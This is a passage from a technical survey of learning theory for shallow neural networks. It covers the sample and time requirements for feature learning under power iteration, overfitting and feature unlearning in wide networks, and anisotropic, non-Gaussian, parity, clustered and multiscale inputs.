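The starting weights are tiny, and the activation is locally quadratic, with σ′(0) = 0 and σ″(0) = 1. The gradient for a neuron with weights w is then proportional to Sw, where S is the average of ℓ′(0, y_i) x_i x_iᵀ over the training examples. With a suitable learning rate and weight decay, the old weights cancel in each update, so a step replaces w with a multiple of Sw. Repeating this step is power iteration, which amplifies the eigenvectors of S with the largest eigenvalues. At a small learning rate, most of w would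 remain after each step, and the argument would fail.

Let 1 be the largest eigenvalue that belongs to the features and 1/κ the smallest. The noise in S has size √(d/n). After T steps, starting from a random vector of length 1, the relevant components are

weakest feature: κ^(−T) / √d

noise: (d/n)^(T/2)

The feature exceeds the noise if n is at least d^(1+1/T) κ², and this requirement falls as the number of steps T grows. But more steps also make the strong features dominate the weak ones. The estimated eigenvectors are slightly rotated, so part of a strong feature's component appears along the weak one. Keeping this part small requires n to be at least about d T² κ^(2T), up to a factor of log d.

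For κ = 2, without constants and logarithms, the two conditions require these values of n/d:

| Steps T | To keep weak features distinct | To suppress noise, d = 1,000 | To suppress noise, d = 10^9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4,000 | 4 billion |
| 2 | 64 | 130 | 130,000 |
| 3 | 580 | 40 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 4,100 | 22 | 710 |

With a single step, the network needs about d² examples, as in earlier work. The optimal number of steps, T, grows like √(log d), and the required sample size is then d times a factor that grows more slowly than any power of d. This factor rises only from about 130 to about 4,000 when d increases a million-fold. With the logarithms included, however, the bound at d = 1,000 is higher than d².

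The computing time is proportional to the product of the number of examples, the dimension d, the neuron count and the number of steps. There are about d examples, and the neuron count and number of steps grow more slowly than any power of d, so the total is about d². The exponent cannot be improved, because just reading about d examples with d coordinates each takes about d² time.

Because S must contain a signal for every feature from the start, the theorem excludes targets in which a feature can be detected only after the network has learned others, as in staircase targets. Whether S contains the signal also depends on the loss. Zhang and colleagues trained 4 neurons with a cosine activation on h_4(v_1·x) + h_4(v_2·x), at d = 200, 300 and 500. With the Huber loss, the best overlap rose from near 0 to near 1 at about n/d = 20 in all three dimensions. With the squared loss, it stayed near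 0 even at n/d = 80, because h_4 itself has no degree-2 term to produce a signal in S. The experiment doesn't rule out success at a higher ratio, since *Repetita Iuvant* shows that reusing the data can reveal such a feature.

Another experiment trained both layers together with Adam on the target (v_1·x)² + ½(v_2·x)². The number of examples needed to reach a given test error scaled as a power of d, with an exponent that fell towards 1 as d grew. Stopping the first layer early may therefore be needed more for the proof than for training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training the second layer at the same time automatically stops the power iteration at the right moment.

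### When wide networks overfit

Wide networks learn an easy feature before they overfit, whereas a single neuron overfits before it learns a hard one. In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) train both layers by gradient flow on noisy labels. The target has one feature and a degree-1 term, and the network's output is the average of m neurons with second-layer weights c_i. They keep the number of examples per first-layer weight, n/(md), fixed as the network grows. In their main example this ratio is 0.3, so the network has enough parameters to fit the noise completely.

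Fitting noise takes large second-layer weights. By a theorem of Peter Bartlett, the average product of the network's outputs with random labels is at most a constant times

C √(d/n)

where C is the average size of the second-layer weights. With n proportional to md, this is about C/√m, so the network cannot fit noise of fixed strength until C has grown to about √m. From a start of order 1, this growth takes a long time.

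The table shows the stages for two initialisations. Time is the learning rate η times the number of full-batch steps, up to a constant.

| Time | Second layer starts at order 1 | Second layer starts at order √m |
|---|---|---|
| 1/m | Little change | The network learns the linear part of the target with tiny movements |
| 1 | Neurons turn towards the feature, and training and test error fall together | Neurons move far, but at right angles to the feature; the training error falls and the test error does not |
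| m | The second layer grows to order √m, and the network fits the noise | The second layer grows further if it was too small to fit the noise |

The second column is for mean-field scaling and the third is for lazy training. In one example, the target equals the activation and has a degree-1 term of variance 0.9 and a degree-3 term of variance 0.17, and the label noise has variance 0.09. With the smaller initialisation, the test error falls to 0.045, half the noise variance and the lowest possible value. With the larger initialisation, Montanari and Urbani's formula gives a test-error plateau of at least 0.13, because the network learns only the linear part.

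On a fixed dataset, the mean-field description needs a correction to the second-layer weights that grows like t/m, where t is the time, and becomes important when t is of order m. The overlap with the feature then falls to about 1/√m, the training error goes to zero, and the test error rises to that of a kernel method. Montanari and Urbani call this last stage feature unlearning. Online SGD has no such stage, since it never sees an example twice and the effect of label noise depends on the learning rate.

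Training should therefore stop after the first stage. Wider networks leave more time to stop before overfitting. At η = 0.1 and m = 1,000, ignoring constants, learning takes tens of steps and overfitting takes about 10,000. But wider networks in this comparison also have proportionally more data, so the result does not show that widening a network delays overfitting on the same dataset.

The derivation replaces the network's errors with Gaussian random functions that have the same averages and correlations. Simulations with real networks at d = 200 followed the resulting curves closely. Without this approximation, Montanari and Urbani prove that the gap between training and test error is at most of order t²/√m, so overfitting cannot start before a time of about m^(1/4). For m = 10,000 this time is 10, while the predicted time is 10,000, so the theorem confirms the delay but not its predicted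 length.

*Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) gives conditions for unlearning in infinitely wide networks trained with large batches. The first layer aligns quickly, and the slow drift of the second layer then determines whether the alignment lasts. A strong leading nonlinear term in the target promotes unlearning, while a larger initial second layer reduces it. In Montanari and Urbani's setting, however, a network whose initial second layer is of order √m learns no features.

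Early stopping is riskier when some features are hard, because stopping as soon as a gap opens between training and test error could miss a feature that would have emerged later. If both theories hold in the same wide network, the time to stop is between order log d, when the hard features have emerged, and order m. Neither paper proves that this window exists. Montanari and Urbani expect their theory to extend to several features, but leave that case open because it requires following training for times that grow with log d.

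## Inputs that are not isotropic Gaussian

Nearly all the conditions so far assume that the input coordinates are independent, are Gaussian and have equal variance. Pixels, words and gene measurements violate all three assumptions. If only one assumption changes at a time, many of the conditions keep their form, but the quantities that replace d and the information exponent k can be very different.

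### Unequal variances

Suppose the input x is still Gaussian but has a covariance matrix Q, so that its variance along a unit direction u is uᵀQu. Braun, Minh and Imaizumi (2025), in *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data*, train one ReLU neuron on such inputs with online SGD and the correlation loss, without rescaling the weights. Their conditions replace d by a ratio, which acts as an effective dimension:

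D = tr Q / vᵀQv

The ratio D = tr Q / vᵀQv is the total variance of the input divided by its variance along the feature v. It measures noise relative to signal, because each example moves the neuron's weights along a vector whose squared length is about tr Q, and only about vᵀQv of that squared length comes from the component along v. When the input has the same variance in every direction, D equals the input dimension d.

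The overlap becomes the correlation between w·x and v·x. If v is an eigenvector of Q, this correlation is about D^(-1/2) at a random start. Weak recovery then takes slightly more than D^(k−1) steps for k ≥ 3 and about D (log D)² steps for k = 2, the same powers as in the isotropic case but with D in place of d. Because ReLU has no odd Hermite terms above degree 1, the theorem applies only to k = 1 and even k.

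Take d = 1,000 and let the variance along v differ from the variance in all other directions, which are equal. Without constants, and with the variance in those other directions set to 1:

| Variance along v, relative to the rest | D | Starting overlap | Steps, k = 2 | Steps, k = 4 | η, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 144 | 0.083 | 900 | 3 million | 2 × 10^-5 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 12,000 | 1 billion | 10^-6 |
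| 1/7 | 7,000 | 0.012 | 140,000 | 340 billion | 5 × 10^-8 |

When k = 4, a sevenfold change in variance changes the training length by a factor of more than 300. A single strong direction unrelated to the feature does little harm, since it raises D only from 1,000 to 1,006. If half of all directions had seven times the feature's variance, D would be 4,000.

Braun and colleagues compared the first two rows in a simulation with k = 2. Over 40,000 steps, the neuron learned much faster when the inputs varied more along the feature. Both runs used the same learning rate, so the comparison doesn't test whether higher variance along the feature also permits a larger learning rate. The theorem assumes that the variance along v is a fixed fraction of the largest variance. For features with much lower variance, Braun and colleagues suggest estimating Q and correcting the inputs first.

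When the input variances follow a power law, a few summary quantities no longer describe training. *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence* (Braun, Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) derives an infinite hierarchy of equations for phase retrieval on such inputs. The neuron leaves its random initialisation quickly but converges slowly, learning the low-variance directions last.

### When a strong direction repels the neuron

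A strong direction can also prevent learning, even if it is exactly the feature. Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data*, study a spiked covariance, in which the variance along one direction is 1 + κ times the variance elsewhere. They keep the neuron's weights at length 1 and use the squared loss. For a ReLU neuron, k > 2 and a spike along v, they prove that the overlap stays of order d^(-1/2) forever, with probability at least 99%, if κ lies between a constant and about

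d^((k−2)/(k−1))

For k = 4 and d = 1,000, this upper limit is about 100. More data would not help, because the theorem already uses the average loss.

The cause is the average of f(x)² in the squared loss. For isotropic inputs and weights of length 1, this average is constant. With a spike, it grows as the neuron turns towards v, because the neuron's input then varies more, so this term pushes the neuron away from v. The repulsion is proportional to the overlap q, while the attraction to the feature is proportional to q^(k−1) and so is much weaker at a random start. The correlation loss does not include the average of f(x)², which helps explain why Braun and colleagues get the opposite result. The symmetry argument for swapping the two losses therefore fails when the variances are unequal.

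Dividing w·x by its standard deviation, much as batch normalisation does, removes the repulsion. In the analysis by Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues, training with a strong, well-aligned spike then needs about d^(3+ν) examples for any small ν > 0, regardless of k. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse covariance lowers this to d^(1+ν). If the spike is too weak or poorly aligned, the requirement remains d^k, as in earlier work on the same full-batch method with isotropic inputs.

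### The length of an input

A Gaussian vector has a random direction and an independent random length. Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition*, keep the uniformly random direction but allow any distribution of lengths, and the label may depend on the length as well. In place of Hermite polynomials they use spherical harmonics, the corresponding polynomials on a sphere, of which there are about d^ℓ at degree ℓ. Let S_ℓ, between 0 and 1, measure how much the label and the length together reveal about the feature at degree ℓ. For ℓ ≥ 2, the lower bounds for learning from that degree are

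examples: d^(ℓ/2) / S_ℓ

running time: d^ℓ / S_ℓ

A learner can choose the cheapest degree, but the degree that needs the fewest examples may not be the fastest. Suppose S_4 is of order 1, S_2 is d^(-3/2) and the other degrees contain no signal. At d = 1,000, without constants:

| Degree used | Examples | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 million | 32 billion |
| 4 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

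Using 32 times less data costs 32 times more computation. Joshi and colleagues conclude that, for some distributions, probably no algorithm achieves both optima.

Gaussian inputs allow both at once, but only for methods that use the length of x. That is surprising, since the length contains no information about v and varies by only about 2% at d = 1,000. It helps because it makes a faint low-degree signal visible. For the target z² exp(−z²), with generative exponent s = 4, the signal S_2 is about 1/d, so degree 2 needs d² examples, which matches the query bound of d^(s/2). For s = 3 and d = 1,000, without constants and logarithms, the costs are:

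| Method | Examples | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral method that uses the length | 32,000 | 32 million |
| Tensor method that ignores it | 32,000 | 1 trillion |
| Online SGD | 1 million | 1 billion |

Online SGD behaves almost identically if every input is rescaled to the same length, so it belongs with the methods that do not use input length. Joshi and colleagues prove that any such method needs a running time of at least about d^s, which SGD achieves. Smoothing the loss reduces the number of examples needed because it shifts weight to the low-degree terms.

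Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig (2023), in *On Single Index Models beyond Gaussian Data*, prove that if the link function is known, SGD can recover the feature even for some input distributions that are not spherically symmetric.

### Which details of the coordinates matter

Gheissari and Jagannath (2025) prove in *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* that the overlaps and lengths follow the same limiting differential equations as for Gaussian inputs for any independent input coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. For example, each coordinate could be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The theorem covers a number of steps proportional to d, at a learning rate proportional to 1/d. The critical learning rate is still of order 1/d.

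The loss must be smooth, the coordinates must have enough finite moments, and the features and starting weights must be spread over many coordinates, with no entry larger than about d^(-3/8), which is 0.07 at d = 1,000. The neuron's input w·x is then a sum of many small independent terms, so it is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. Most of the proof shows that training does not concentrate the weights on a few coordinates.

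Phase retrieval on ±1 inputs shows why it matters how evenly v is spread across the coordinates. Training follows the Gaussian equations when v is spread evenly, but if v is a coordinate axis, the label x_1² is always 1 and there is nothing to learn. The starting weights also matter, because the initial change in length of a neuron that starts on a coordinate axis depends on the average of x_1⁴ − 1, which is 2 for Gaussian inputs and 0 for ±1 inputs.

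Universality also fails near a random start, where the overlap is about d^(-1/2) and the non-Gaussian corrections can be as large. For a target with terms of degrees 2 and 3 and inputs with a skewed distribution, Gheissari and Jagannath prove that these corrections change the path of the overlap even as d grows. Their theorem therefore supports carrying over the 1/d dividing line and the later descent from Gaussian inputs, but not the powers of d for the long search near the random start.

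### Parity and XOR

A sparse parity is the product of k unknown coordinates of a ±1 input. Its features are coordinate axes, so the universality theorem does not apply. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites Kou and colleagues for the result that learning a sparse parity requires about d^(k−1) examples, the same power of d as for Gaussian inputs with exponent k. A variant of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient entry learns the parity with about this many examples in about log d steps.

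For k = 2, the parity is the XOR function. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that ordinary minibatch SGD learns y = −x_1x_2 from d polylog(d) examples, while kernel methods need about d². A ReLU network trains both layers together on the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification. With θ = 1/(log d)^C for a constant C, the conditions are:

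- a batch size of at least d/θ;
- a width m between 1/θ and d^C;
- a learning rate η between d^(-C) and θ;
- first-layer weights that start at length θ/√m, with second-layer weights of the same size and random signs.

The expected loss then becomes small within C log(d)/η steps. The same η applies to weights of length 1, because the lengths of the two layers cancel. As in other large-batch training, η can be far larger than 1/d.

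Training begins with a signal-finding phase. The network's output is close to zero, so the neurons hardly affect one another. A neuron with a positive second-layer weight gains a component along x_1 − x_2, where the label is +1, and one with a negative weight gains a component along x_1 + x_2. These components start small and grow exponentially, which explains the factor log d. Only a small fraction of the neurons has to find these directions.

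In the signal-heavy phase that follows, these neurons dominate the output. The weights in each layer make those in the other grow faster, so the aligned neurons outgrow the rest until the network fits all four combinations of x_1 and x_2. Glasgow warns that with a fixed second layer, the irrelevant components could grow almost as fast as the relevant ones unless the four combinations stayed balanced.

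The sample size is nearly optimal for methods that treat all rotations of the input alike. A search over pairs of coordinates would need far less data. At d = 1,000 there are 499,500 pairs, and about 30 examples would almost certainly be enough to identify the right one. The theorem doesn't specify the power of the logarithm, so it doesn't yield a numerical prediction at practical sizes.

### Width, data and luck

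The earlier paper *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) studied learning parities from a fixed dataset. It interpreted a query lower bound as a trade-off in which a network succeeds only with enough neurons, examples, training steps or lucky random guesses. In theory and experiments, extra width and sparse initial weights reduced the amount of data needed. Extra width helps because a network with more neurons is more likely to have some that start well.

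Suppose each neuron starts with non-zero weights on 10 random coordinates out of 100. The chance that these include all three coordinates of a parity is about 1 in 1,350, so a network with several thousand neurons will probably contain a few that include all three. The search in those neurons is then over 10 coordinates instead of 100. Sparse initialisation works here because the features lie along the coordinate axes, and it would not help with a feature spread over all coordinates.

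*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) later mapped test error on sparse parities against dataset size and training noise. Networks trained by SGD with added noise switched from high to low error as the dataset grew or the noise fell. Moderate noise, around 0.05, reduced the dataset size at which learning began. A basic mean-field theory predicted the transition, but made it less sharp than observed and put it in the wrong place. Adding one set of variables brought the theory close to the observed transition in both respects.

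### Inputs that reveal the features

Parities are hard to learn partly because their inputs are uniformly distributed. If the three coordinates of x_1x_2x_3 have mean 1/2 instead of 0, the covariance between the label and x_1 becomes 3/16, so the target gains a degree-1 signal. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) finds that most sparse functions have leap 1 after a random shift of the mean, and can then be learned from a number of examples linear in d.

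Correlations between coordinates can have a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues mention earlier work in which correlated features lower the effective information exponent. For example, if z_1 and z_2 have correlation ρ and z_3 is independent of both, the product z_1z_2z_3 has covariance ρ with z_3, so its exponent drops from 3 to 1.

Successive examples can also be correlated. In *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026), the inputs come from a random walk that flips coordinates over time. If two successive inputs differ in one coordinate, the label changes exactly when the parity includes that coordinate. A two-layer ReLU network with about d neurons learns any parity of fixed size k in order d steps, with batches of order d. The power of d no longer depends on k, but the theorem requires a training method that does not use a standard loss on individual examples.

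The dependence on d almost disappears when many coordinates measure the same thing. Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026), in *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, generate inputs from a fixed number of hidden ±1 variables. Each hidden variable has its own cluster of coordinates, which are noisy copies of it, and the label can be any function of the hidden variables. The input of a randomly initialised neuron then depends on every hidden variable by an amount that does not shrink with d, so there is no long search. One large step on the first layer, followed by training of the second, needs about

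(log d)² · d / M

examples, where M is the sum of the squared signal strengths of all coordinates. If each copy is wrong 25% of the time, M is d/4 and the requirement is about 4(log d)², apart from constants. Going from d = 1,000 to d = 1,000,000 then multiplies the number of examples by 4. For a parity of three independent coordinates, the factor would be a million. The constants grow exponentially with the number of hidden variables, so that number has to be small.

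### Structure at several scales

In images, nearby pixels form local patterns, which combine into larger ones. *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (Bruna, 2026) defines a target function with this structure, built from K layers. For K = 2, the input consists of L patches with L Gaussian coordinates each. The target applies the same single-index function φ(v_1·patch) to every patch, then applies φ(v_2·results) to the L results. The input dimension is d = L², but there are only 2L unknown weights. With K layers, d = L^K.

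The student has the same layered structure, and all its layers train together. If φ has information exponent 1 and the features are spread over many coordinates, each layer's overlap grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other layers' overlaps. With the correlation loss and a favourable random start, which has a fixed positive probability, the conditions are

η ~ L^(-K/2)

T ~ L^(K−1)

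up to logarithms. These are the powers for a single neuron with exponent K in dimension L, even though φ itself has exponent 1. In terms of the full input dimension, T is d^((K−1)/K), which is less than d because the patches share their weights. A spectral method needs only about L^(K/2) examples, with K/2 rounded up. Under further conditions on φ, Bruna proves that two-layer networks cannot approximate such targets efficiently, since the power of L in the required width rises as the permitted error falls.

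The choice of loss also matters. The squared loss adds a term of order L^(-1/2) to the gradient that carries no information about the features, while the useful part is of order L^(-(K−1)/2). For K = 3 and L = 100, these are 0.1 and 0.01, so the uninformative term dominates. For K = 2 they are of the same order, and Dai and Bruna (2026) prove in *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* that SGD with the squared loss still succeeds. Weak recovery takes about L (log L)² examples at a learning rate of about 1/(L log L). Reaching an overlap of 1 − ε takes another L log(1/ε) examples at a learning rate of about 1/L.

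The second layer's inputs are never Gaussian, because they are the outputs of φ. As in the universality theorem, the proof relies on sums of many small terms being nearly Gaussian. If φ has an information exponent above 1, the signal at a random initialisation is smaller than the error of this approximation. Online SGD failed to learn in this case in simulations by Dai and Bruna.

### Images and text

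Real inputs have far fewer degrees of freedom than coordinates. Cornacchia and Massoulié cite estimates of about 15 for MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and about 50 for the photographs in CIFAR-10. Using the pixel count as d would therefore probably overstate the difficulty, but these estimates are not enough to determine the right value. The effective dimension D, for example, also depends on how much the inputs vary along the feature.

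A direct test would be to train networks at several input dimensions and compare the number of examples they need with the predicted power of d. No such test on images seems to have been published. The scaling laws measured for language models do not involve the input dimension, so they don't test the conditions on d either. Cornacchia and Massoulié do test their clustered model on real data, but they use measurements of gene activity in single cells rather than images.

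Such a test would be hard to design. In real data, nobody knows the target features or the exponent k in advance. Researchers can vary d by changing image resolution, but this also changes the correlations between pixels.
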